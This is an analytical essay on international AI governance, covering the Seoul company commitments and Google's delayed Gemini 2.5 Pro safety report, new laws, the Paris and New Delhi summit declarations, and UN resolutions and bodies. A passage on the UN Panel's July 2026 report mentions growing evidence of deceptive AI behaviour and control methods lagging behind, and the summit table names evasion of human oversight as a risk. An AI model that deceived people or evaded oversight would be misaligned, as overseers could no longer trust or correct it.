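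In May 2024 an online commentary, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, warned that people might not notice if a company wrote a basically meaningless framework. People did notice, because monitors with no official role compared the documents line by line, without help from the governments that had obtained the promises.

### British parliamentarians write to Google

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It labelled the release experimental, but within days made the model available to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. It published no safety report. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told the website TechCrunch on 3 April that there was no report because the release was experimental, and that Google had already run safety tests.

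Journalists were the first to bring up Seoul. On 9 April 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* contrasted the missing report with Google's promise to disclose what its models can do and how it assesses their risks. Google replied that it had tested the model before release. According to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google did not say whether Britain's AI Security Institute had been involved, though the magazine had asked directly.

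Google published a model card, its usual form of safety report, on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. A 17-page version with results of specific evaluations followed on 28 April. The evaluations showed that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. The new version mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them.

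PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, planned a protest for the end of June 2025 and had its volunteers email their representatives. This led to its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August and addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. The published list has 63 signatories, though press reports said 60. Fourteen were MPs, 22 were members of the House of Lords, and 27 were members of the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, Iqbal Mohamed and Baroness Foster.

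The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They cited three passages in which Google had promised to assess risks before deploying a model, taking account of outside evaluations; to be publicly transparent about how it was keeping its commitments; and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved. They also rejected Doshi's explanation before receiving any reply, writing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

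The first two passages were weaker than the letter suggested. Companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the promise of transparency sets no date and exempts sensitive commercial information. The text also defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. For Google this is the United States, so Google had not clearly promised to let a British institute test its model first.

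The third passage, paragraph VIII, was much harder to evade. It requires a company only to explain whether it involves anyone, so Google could have complied by admitting that it had involved nobody. Google gave no full answer for five months. PauseAI fairly said in its background document that Google had violated the spirit of the first commitment but had explicitly violated paragraph VIII.

Google defended its compliance with the commitments rather than dismissing them as voluntary. A spokesperson told TIME, which had seen the letter before publication, that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and that its checks included testing by the British institute and others. Google now named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other testers. It also disclosed that it had given the British institute access only after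 the model's release on 25 March. Paragraph VIII required this information, and disclosing it made Google look worse, because a government tester that receives a model after the public does can't warn anyone before the release.

The parliamentarians quoted the commitments against Google, which had signed them, and Google answered in the same terms but changed its conduct only slightly. They had asked for a definition of deployment, a timetable for future safety reports, and the names of outside testers and the dates of testing for every model. Google gave some of the names and one approximate date for one model. In its statement, which Nolan (2025) also reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust' over delayed Gemini*, Google conceded neither of the other demands and said it stood by its testing and reporting. TIME's questions may have done as much as the letter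 to get Google to disclose the names.

Other developers behaved similarly. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI in Britain, said the group chose Google because DeepMind is based in London. By then xAI had released Grok 4 without any safety report. OpenAI had declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model", and the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models. In Schimmelfennig's terms, OpenAI denied that the norm applied to the case. This defence is convenient for developers because they can often decide for themselves which of their models to call frontier or experimental.

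The letter contained no requests to the British government, which had obtained the commitments. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had said before the 2024 election that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. Miller concluded that voluntary promises were not working and that Britain needed real regulation.

### Did the commitments become law?

The strongest case for Seoul is that companies promised to write safety frameworks, most of the leading ones did, and lawmakers then made such documents compulsory. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. As Stelling and colleagues explain,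 the law also covers models used only internally and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

The dates weaken this story, because the EU and California efforts both began before any company signed anything in Seoul. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so they had already decided to regulate these models and to use a code of practice for the details. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024 that would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols. The governor vetoed it that September, and Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year.

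Experts drafted the EU code after Seoul, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act came later still, so the Seoul commitments could have influenced all three. A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that the Seoul text and the laws could both be based on the frameworks Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023. Stelling and colleagues connect the laws to the companies' frameworks but don't attribute the EU code or SB 53 to the Seoul commitments. Unless the drafters say that Seoul was their model, the link is an inference from timing and similar wording.

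The Seoul commitments probably made the laws easier to pass, which is a more modest role than turning a promise into law. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a practice, others find it harder to claim that it is impractical. After ten of the sixteen original signers had published a framework, a lobbyist could hardly tell legislators in New York or California that writing one would ruin the industry. The commitments also remain in diplomatic use, and the Paris Call of November 2026 cites them.

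The ratchet is least convincing when applied to governments. California and New York signed nothing in Seoul. The EU did, but it already had its law. The American federal government recognised its role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks, but still relies on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Britain, which co-hosted the summit, has not passed its AI bill.

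For companies, the answer to the fourth question is partly yes. Nine more companies now have frameworks, and the law in some of the largest developers' main markets requires those developers to have one. The nine published mainly because they had said they would by a certain date, and nobody had to shame them first. This fits the sincere or bargaining accounts of why they signed at least as well as it fits entrapment.

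The laws may also discourage companies from improving their frameworks. If California can fine a developer for departing from its own framework, a vague one is safer to publish. It remains unclear what would count as a violation, and it will be hard to prove that a company that promised only to "consider" a pause has broken its promise.

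## The summit declarations of Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

The two summits after Seoul produced declarations with many more signers and fewer promises. France hosted the first in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host, and 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed its statement. (The Paris Call of November 2026 is a separate text.) India hosted the next in New Delhi a year later, and 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency endorsed the declaration. The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris but joined in New Delhi, so comparing the two texts can help show what drawbacks a government expects from signing.

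### Paris leaves out the severe risks

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with its list of signers. The statement sets six priorities: wider access to AI, AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", innovation without concentrated markets, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and closer international coordination. The signers welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and called for a network of others to study its effects on work. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both under the United Nations.

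An outsider could check whether an observatory had opened, but the statement sets no deadlines. Governments could also take part in the projects without signing it. Britain did not sign, but that same week it joined the network of observatories on work.

The Paris statement does not address severe risk. Governments had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, and ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready by the Paris summit. The Paris signers commended both summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments launched there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity".

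Some people objected at once. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, said the agenda lacked the "safety commitments of previous summits", according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. But the philosopher John Tasioulas, in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the shift from talk of existential threats to human rights, sustainability and the future of work, which on this view corrected an imbalance. Even so, the declaration made it harder to hold a government to the Bletchley warnings, because the government could now point to a newer text with other priorities.

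### What the signers wanted

*JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (Dayton Daily News, 2025) reported that the French organisers hoped the summit would bring investment to Europe's AI industry. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, presented Europe as a "third way" between the United States and China and announced new investments (Adamson and Madhani, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, 2025). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced that an EU initiative had reached €200 billion in AI investment. Macron also defended regulation, but a statement about access and jobs promoted France better than one about catastrophe would have.

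The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all EU member governments had voted to endorse the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February, before the summit began. The notice classifies the statement as "NBI", for non-binding instrument.

Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said that China wanted to help set the rules for AI, while other Chinese officials attacked Western limits on access to the technology. The statement's passages on digital divides support that complaint. Adamson and Madhani called China's signature a surprise because of its human rights record. The statement calls for AI that is "human rights based", so China comes closest of the Paris signers to making a tactical concession. It has many accusers, and it gave up nothing by accepting those words. But there is no sign that its accusers had asked it to sign or that it signed to quiet them.

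India gained standing as co-host. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks and uphold shared values, according to The Wire.

### The American and British refusals

The United States declined to explain its refusal, as the Law Gazette noted. Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit came closest to an explanation. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", Vance said, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago." He said he would talk about AI opportunity instead, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He also warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes heavy regulation, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance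 Resets the Global AI Agenda* for changing the terms of the international debate.

LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'* mentions reports that the Americans disliked some of the declaration's wording, which included "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes wide speculation that the language on diversity and inclusion was part of the problem. If so, the objection was new, because the Biden administration had signed the Bletchley Declaration fifteen months earlier. The opening paragraph of the text published by the UK government welcomes efforts to promote "inclusive economic growth" and "sustainable development" and to protect human rights.

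Britain agreed with much of the statement but felt that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it", a spokesperson said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied following Washington: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". The next day the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told MPs that national security had "prevented us from signing" (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025)). Other British explanations were vaguer. In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, a Downing Street official gave the same reasons but also said that the text did not reflect British positions on opportunity and security. The minister responsible for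 AI said there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*).

A note at the head of the statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, limits it to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Britain had run the first of those summits and co-hosted the second, so it had little basis for objecting to the exclusion of military AI. It had a better case if it meant hacking and biological weapons, which had worried the Bletchley signers and which the Paris statement left out. Britain could then have said that Paris fell short of Bletchley, but its published explanations did not make the comparison.

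Ministers also did not say what wording would have satisfied them. A peer or MP asked on 12 February whether Britain would suggest any amendments, and Lord Vallance, a science minister, named none in his written reply (Westminster Brief). In April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked Vallance which words the government had wanted removed, and he offered to write to her. In a letter that July, another minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same two reasons as in February, in almost the same words. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

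### New Delhi finds words that everyone will accept

The New Delhi declaration is dated 19 February 2026. The official version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The countries include the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. The declaration had 88 endorsers on 21 February, and three more joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

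The declaration deals with safety under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". The signers say "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to getting the most benefit from the technology. They consider it important to deepen their understanding of "potential security aspects", and they recognise the value of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that allow innovation. They also recognise a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that anyone may use. The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times.

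Most of the rest follows the same pattern. The signers "take note of" a charter on access to AI, a playbook on training workers and a network of scientific institutions. Taking note of these commits them to no further action. According to Dawn, critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that its officials circulated on 10 February, already contains the safety passage word for word. Governments therefore had more than a week to ask for stronger wording, and any that did were unsuccessful.

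Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that "We totally reject global governance of AI", and that countries that wanted AI to serve their people should not join efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed self-determination (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The United States then endorsed a declaration that many people would call purely symbolic. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be open to cooperation as long as it is voluntary and creates no new international body. The United States also had a commercial interest, and much of Kratsios's speech promoted a programme for exporting American chips and models, with new government finance for buyers in developing countries.

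India wanted the summit to show off its technology and bring AI to more of the world. It opened the event to 300,000 people, and Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the boost to investment at $200 billion. TIME thought that the summit, like the one in Paris, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for its host as a venue for diplomacy. China endorsed the declaration even though, according to TIME, it hardly took part in the summit, which suggests that signing required little of a government.

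The table lists both declarations alongside the earlier ones. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement, which had more signers than the leaders' statement and covered risk in more detail.

| | Signers | Dated promises | Words on severe risk | Follow-up procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | None | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Another meeting in 2024, with no duty to report |
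| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | An ambition to develop proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit | Names chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight | No review of the new promises |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | None | Names four later events at which to "follow up", without saying how |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None | None | None beyond "continued cooperation" |

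The growth in signers is less impressive than it looks. The Bletchley countries already represented most of the world's population, as Saqib Bhatti, then a technology minister, told MPs after Seoul (Parallel Parliament). The later summits mainly added smaller states, and the large ones stayed or returned because the declarations required less of them.

### Critics point to the earlier summits

Britain was easier to accuse of inconsistency than the United States, because its new Labour government had kept taking credit for Bletchley. In January 2025 a minister cited the Bletchley Declaration when describing British leadership and said that Britain would play "a key role" in Paris (UK Parliament's *FST letter on AI governance*). After Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won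 credibility" on safe AI (Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025)).

Lord Clement-Jones came closer to the kind of accusation that entrapment requires. On 29 April 2025 he reminded the House of Lords that Britain had signed the Seoul communiqué and hosted the Bletchley summit, and asked whether the government was "now going backwards" (Parallel Parliament (2025)). Vallance, a Labour minister, replied that the government was "most certainly not going backwards" and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute. He did not object that the Conservatives had been in office for both summits, and so accepted his opponents' record as the standard for judging his own government. Critics would need that acceptance if they had a promise to cite, but Clement-Jones cited none. He mentioned the earlier summits only as events, and the words he read out came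 from the Paris statement.

In February 2025, Chi Onwurah told Kyle in the Commons that people might be worried by Britain's failure to sign a text that sought open, inclusive and safe AI. Kyle answered with a list of what Britain had signed that week, including statements on cybersecurity and on AI and gender. Parliamentarians raised the refusal at least five times between February and July. They seem to have given less attention to Britain's promises at Bletchley, so it was easier in Westminster to embarrass a government for refusing to sign a declaration than for neglecting one it had signed.

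### Two ways to read a refusal

A refusal to sign can be read as an encouraging sign that declarations can bind, because it suggests that governments expect some texts to have consequences for them. If signatures had no effect, governments would sign everything. The American record supports this interpretation up to a point. The same administration rejected the Paris declaration and accepted the New Delhi one, and the differences between the texts fit its reported objections. The words "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable" were removed, and "open" appears only in "open-source". The New Delhi signers did not mention human rights or the UN's Global Dialogue, which Kratsios accused in his speech of keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear", and they promised to respect national sovereignty.

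But Washington's objection to signing may have had nothing to do with later compliance. The administration was attacking diversity programmes at home, and signing a text on "inclusive" AI would have annoyed its supporters even if nobody ever quoted the text again. The disputed words were about inclusion and sustainability, and the Paris declaration had no sentence on catastrophic risk. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of whether Washington would have rejected one.

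The other interpretation is that refusing had no consequences, which would mean that the signatures at Bletchley and Seoul did not constrain anyone. The refusals alone can't prove this. Neither text obliged its signers to sign the next one, and other governments dropped out too. RUSI reports that several countries from the Bletchley process declined to sign in Paris, and Saudi Arabia, for example, is not on the list of signatories. British ministers also kept attending summits and funding their institute, as they had said they would.

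The American speeches in Paris and New Delhi are better evidence of whether declarations bind governments than the refusal to sign. In 2023 the United States signed the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm. In 2025 its vice president mocked concern about safety in front of many of the governments that had signed the same text, and in 2026 Kratsios dismissed "speculative risks". A government bound by its words should have found this awkward, yet no other government appears to have quoted the Bletchley text to either speaker. The most likely reason is that the United States signed under President Biden, and the audience that matters to President Trump does not hold him to his predecessor's promises.

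Both interpretations can be true of the United States, because its administration was careful about what it signed itself but indifferent to what the previous administration had signed.

Britain's decisions are harder to explain. A lack of clarity on governance and of substance on national security doesn't explain why it refused the Paris declaration but joined the New Delhi one, which is vaguer on governance and offers only "potential security aspects". The simplest explanation is that Britain sided with the United States both times. The trade body UKAI welcomed the Paris refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners, and Tasioulas also saw strategic alignment behind it. But two decisions are weak evidence of a pattern, and British officials may have joined in New Delhi just to avoid questions about another refusal.

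### The four questions, and Geneva

Neither declaration was a tactical concession, because the hosts wanted the texts and the other signers were not trying to quiet critics. Nobody appears to have quoted either declaration against a government that signed it, though two parliamentarians quoted the Paris declaration against a government that had not. By early December 2026 critics had had less than ten months to use the New Delhi declaration, but it is hard to imagine what they would quote from it. No signer has therefore had to answer for what it signed, and none has changed its conduct because of it. Britain's return to the list of signers in New Delhi does not count as a change in conduct, because another signature is not enough and this one brought no new obligation.

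The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives it two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The word "safe" has returned to the priorities, which do not include a review of what governments promised at earlier summits. Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of carrying out the plan. The government expects to spend about six million francs and says sponsors must have no influence (La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026)). The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's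 *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

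## The UN General Assembly resolutions on AI and the bodies they created

Each summit host could start again with a new text and invite different participants. The United Nations General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, keeps its resolutions on record and can create bodies that continue after the meeting ends. It has adopted three resolutions that bear on how governments should manage civilian AI. The United States led the first, China led the second, and the third set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments.

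### The American and Chinese texts

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (78/265), on 21 March 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it with the United States, according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, introduced it by saying that AI posed "existential, universal challenges".

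Much of the resolution is about sharing AI's benefits with developing countries. But in paragraph 5 the Assembly calls on all member states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, or that pose "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights". The Bletchley Declaration is less direct, because its signatories never told one another to stop doing anything. Campaigners could quote the paragraph against a government whose police scan crowds with face recognition, and the government would have to argue that the risks were not "undue".

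The wording on testing new models is softer. In paragraph 6, the Assembly only "encourages" members to promote safe AI, "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities, through measures such as testing for risks "prior to the deployment and use" of a system. A government without a testing law could reply that it did not think one appropriate. The resolution's closest equivalent to the Bletchley warning of catastrophe is a reference to accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors".

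In the resolution's last paragraph, the Assembly acknowledges that the UN system, "consistent with its mandate, uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on safe AI. This looked like a courtesy at the time. Because the United States led the resolution, it can hardly claim that others added the sentence without its knowledge.

China's resolution followed on 1 July 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered 78/311, is about helping poorer countries get the computers, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The Assembly encourages developed countries in particular to give more of this help, including by transferring technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner free to refuse.

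In a more contentious paragraph, the Assembly calls on the international community to provide "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China has long complained that American restrictions on its technology companies are discriminatory. The United States still supported the resolution, as did more than 140 sponsors. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the Americans for their positive role but strongly criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The Treasury issued the final rule that October.

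### What a consensus commits a government to

The Assembly adopted all three resolutions by consensus, meaning that no member asked for a vote. A government may join a consensus because it agrees with the text or because it does not want to be seen objecting. It can also tell the meeting that it interprets a paragraph in its own way or does not accept it. Governments do not sign the resolutions or submit them to their parliaments for ratification. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only recommend how governments should behave at home, so no court will enforce paragraph 5 against them.

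Joining a consensus is therefore an even weaker commitment than signing a summit declaration, since a delegation can join by doing nothing. But unless its delegates recorded an objection that day, the government cannot later say that it opposed the text.

Assembly resolutions have occasionally gained authority over time. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a resolution in 1948, with the Soviet Union abstaining. In 1975 Soviet leaders promised at Helsinki to act in conformity with the Declaration, and dissidents soon quoted it against them. That change took 27 years and two binding treaties on the same subject, so it offers little guidance on what to expect from a resolution that was less than three years old in December 2026.

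The Assembly has much more power over its own bodies. It can decide to create a panel or call a meeting without every government's approval, and the third resolution consists mostly of such decisions.

### The Panel and the Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. It set up two bodies that governments had agreed on in principle a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology.

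The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel analyses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts but does no investigating of its own. It publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs on particular themes. Its co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

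The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners for at most two days a year. The Panel presents its report, delegates compare experiences, and two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. The Assembly gave neither body a budget. The Secretary-General has to support both "within existing resources", and donors may contribute if they do so publicly. Both bodies may deal only with non-military AI.

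Their future is uncertain. The Assembly decided that the Dialogue would meet annually but chose venues only for 2026 and 2027. It will consider whether to continue both bodies during a review of the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. Participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting.

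The resolution does not authorise either body to examine an individual state. The Panel can mention countries when the research covers them, and its first report notes that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. But nobody has asked the Panel to compare governments' promises with their actions, and it can't tell a government to do better because it may not be prescriptive. A delegate to the Dialogue could criticise another government, but that government would be free to ignore the criticism.

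*UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, shows that governments considered stronger terms than those they adopted. The June 2025 draft provided for an Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The July draft provided for governments to negotiate a declaration of "common understandings on priority areas". In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments to agree on such understandings, which then become an input to the 2027 review. A declaration would have given critics another text to quote, and some governments may have opposed it for that reason. They may also have doubted that they could agree on one.

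### The vote of 12 February 2026

In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, sent the Assembly his 40 nominees for the Panel. His *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* says they came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by two UN agencies and a UN office. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel, although the Assembly often makes appointments without a vote and filled two posts on a UN inspection body that way at the same meeting.

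The Assembly appointed all 40 Panel members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine objected to one Panel member, a Russian expert whose links to state institutions it considered a conflict of interest, but it joined the European Union's statement welcoming the Panel.

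Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to keep to its core work on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Lovelace also said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Lovelace objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the members had been chosen, although two of them were American.

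Less than two years earlier, in a resolution the United States led, the Assembly had acknowledged that the UN "uniquely contributes" to consensus on safe AI. American diplomats could fairly reply that contributing to a consensus is different from governing, and that the sentence applies only where the UN acts within its mandate, which was the point in dispute.

The August 2025 resolution would have been harder to disown, because President Trump was already in office when the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, and his diplomats did not ask for a vote. Letting the resolution through was consistent with a complaint about how Guterres chose the members, since they were unknown then. But the charge of overreach was about the mandate, which had not changed.

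Nobody appears to have pointed out either inconsistency. The UN's summary of the meeting, which is not verbatim, doesn't mention any speaker citing the American-led resolution. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that makes up well over half of the Assembly. The bloc's full statement (Group of 77, 2026) "regrets that a vote has been called on such an important matter" but does not mention what the United States had sponsored or accepted before. Mexico also regretted the vote. Spain and Costa Rica, which had led the negotiations on the August text, welcomed the fact that its words had "come to life".

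The Panel's supporters had little reason to embarrass the United States, because they could outvote it in the Assembly. Applicants to the European Community had needed every member's consent, so they had reason to quote reluctant members' past promises back to them. An Assembly majority can create a body over a great power's objection, but it can't make that power cooperate with the body. American cooperation matters here because most of the leading AI developers are American.

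### The first Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about three months' work, and a full one is due in 2027. According to the press release from the United Nations (2026), the report's central dilemma is that policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI was growing and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report also notes that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

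These findings bring back the subject that the Paris and New Delhi declarations had left out, but they are addressed to governments in general. The co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, arguing that this would politicise the evidence. Their decision probably protects the Panel from accusations like Lovelace's, but it also means that critics who want to use the report against a particular government have to make the accusation themselves.

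Delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting was not meant to produce a treaty. Guterres opened it by warning of an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The United States, which had voted against the Panel, took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

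In the written consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

The statements in Geneva suggest that governments treat resolutions the Assembly has already adopted lightly. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compares these statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 did not mention human rights. Yet Japan and Türkiye had sponsored the American-led resolution, in which the Assembly insists that governments respect human rights throughout an AI system's life. Leaving a subject out of one short speech breaks no promise. Another delegate could have asked them about the omission, but the format did not make anyone responsible for doing so.

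The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" identified by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. They are that AI holds promise if countries build capacity as well as gain access; that divides in computing power, data and skills persist; that governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of AI systems; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. A government could agree with all four without changing anything it does. The list leaves out catastrophic risk, which Bengio had raised that week, and any state's earlier commitments.

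The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs, who choose the main topics under the 2025 resolution. South Korea co-hosted the summit where ministers hoped to draft proposals on risk thresholds, but the proposals never appeared. Its ambassador would be well placed to put that work on the agenda, though South Korea would then have to explain why it was not finished.

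### How the UN questions governments about human rights

The UN already has a procedure for questioning governments one at a time. In 2006 the General Assembly created the Human Rights Council and told it to review every member state's human rights record. This Universal Periodic Review began in 2008 and covers each country about once every five years.

The review draws on three documents: the government's own report, a compilation of findings by UN bodies, and a summary of submissions from campaigners and other outsiders. Other governments then question the state's delegation for about three and a half hours and recommend changes. The state has to say which recommendations it accepts, and at its next review the other governments can ask what it has done about them. A government that accepts a recommendation to please its critics therefore makes a new promise under its own name, and other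 governments know roughly when they can follow up on it.

The AI bodies share some features of the human rights procedure. The Panel supplies expert evidence, and the Dialogue brings governments and campaigners together. But no state has to submit a report on itself, and the co-chairs summarise themes instead of recording what each state accepted. The review meetings after Helsinki were closer to that procedure, because delegates could raise a particular government's treatment of particular people.

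A review process for AI would have limits, as the human rights one does. Governments under human rights review often receive vague recommendations and praise from their allies, and they can reject any recommendation without penalty. In November 2025 the United States did not attend its own review. Its absence was still obvious, because the Human Rights Council had scheduled that country's review for a set date. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance does not schedule reviews of individual governments, so no government can be seen to miss one.

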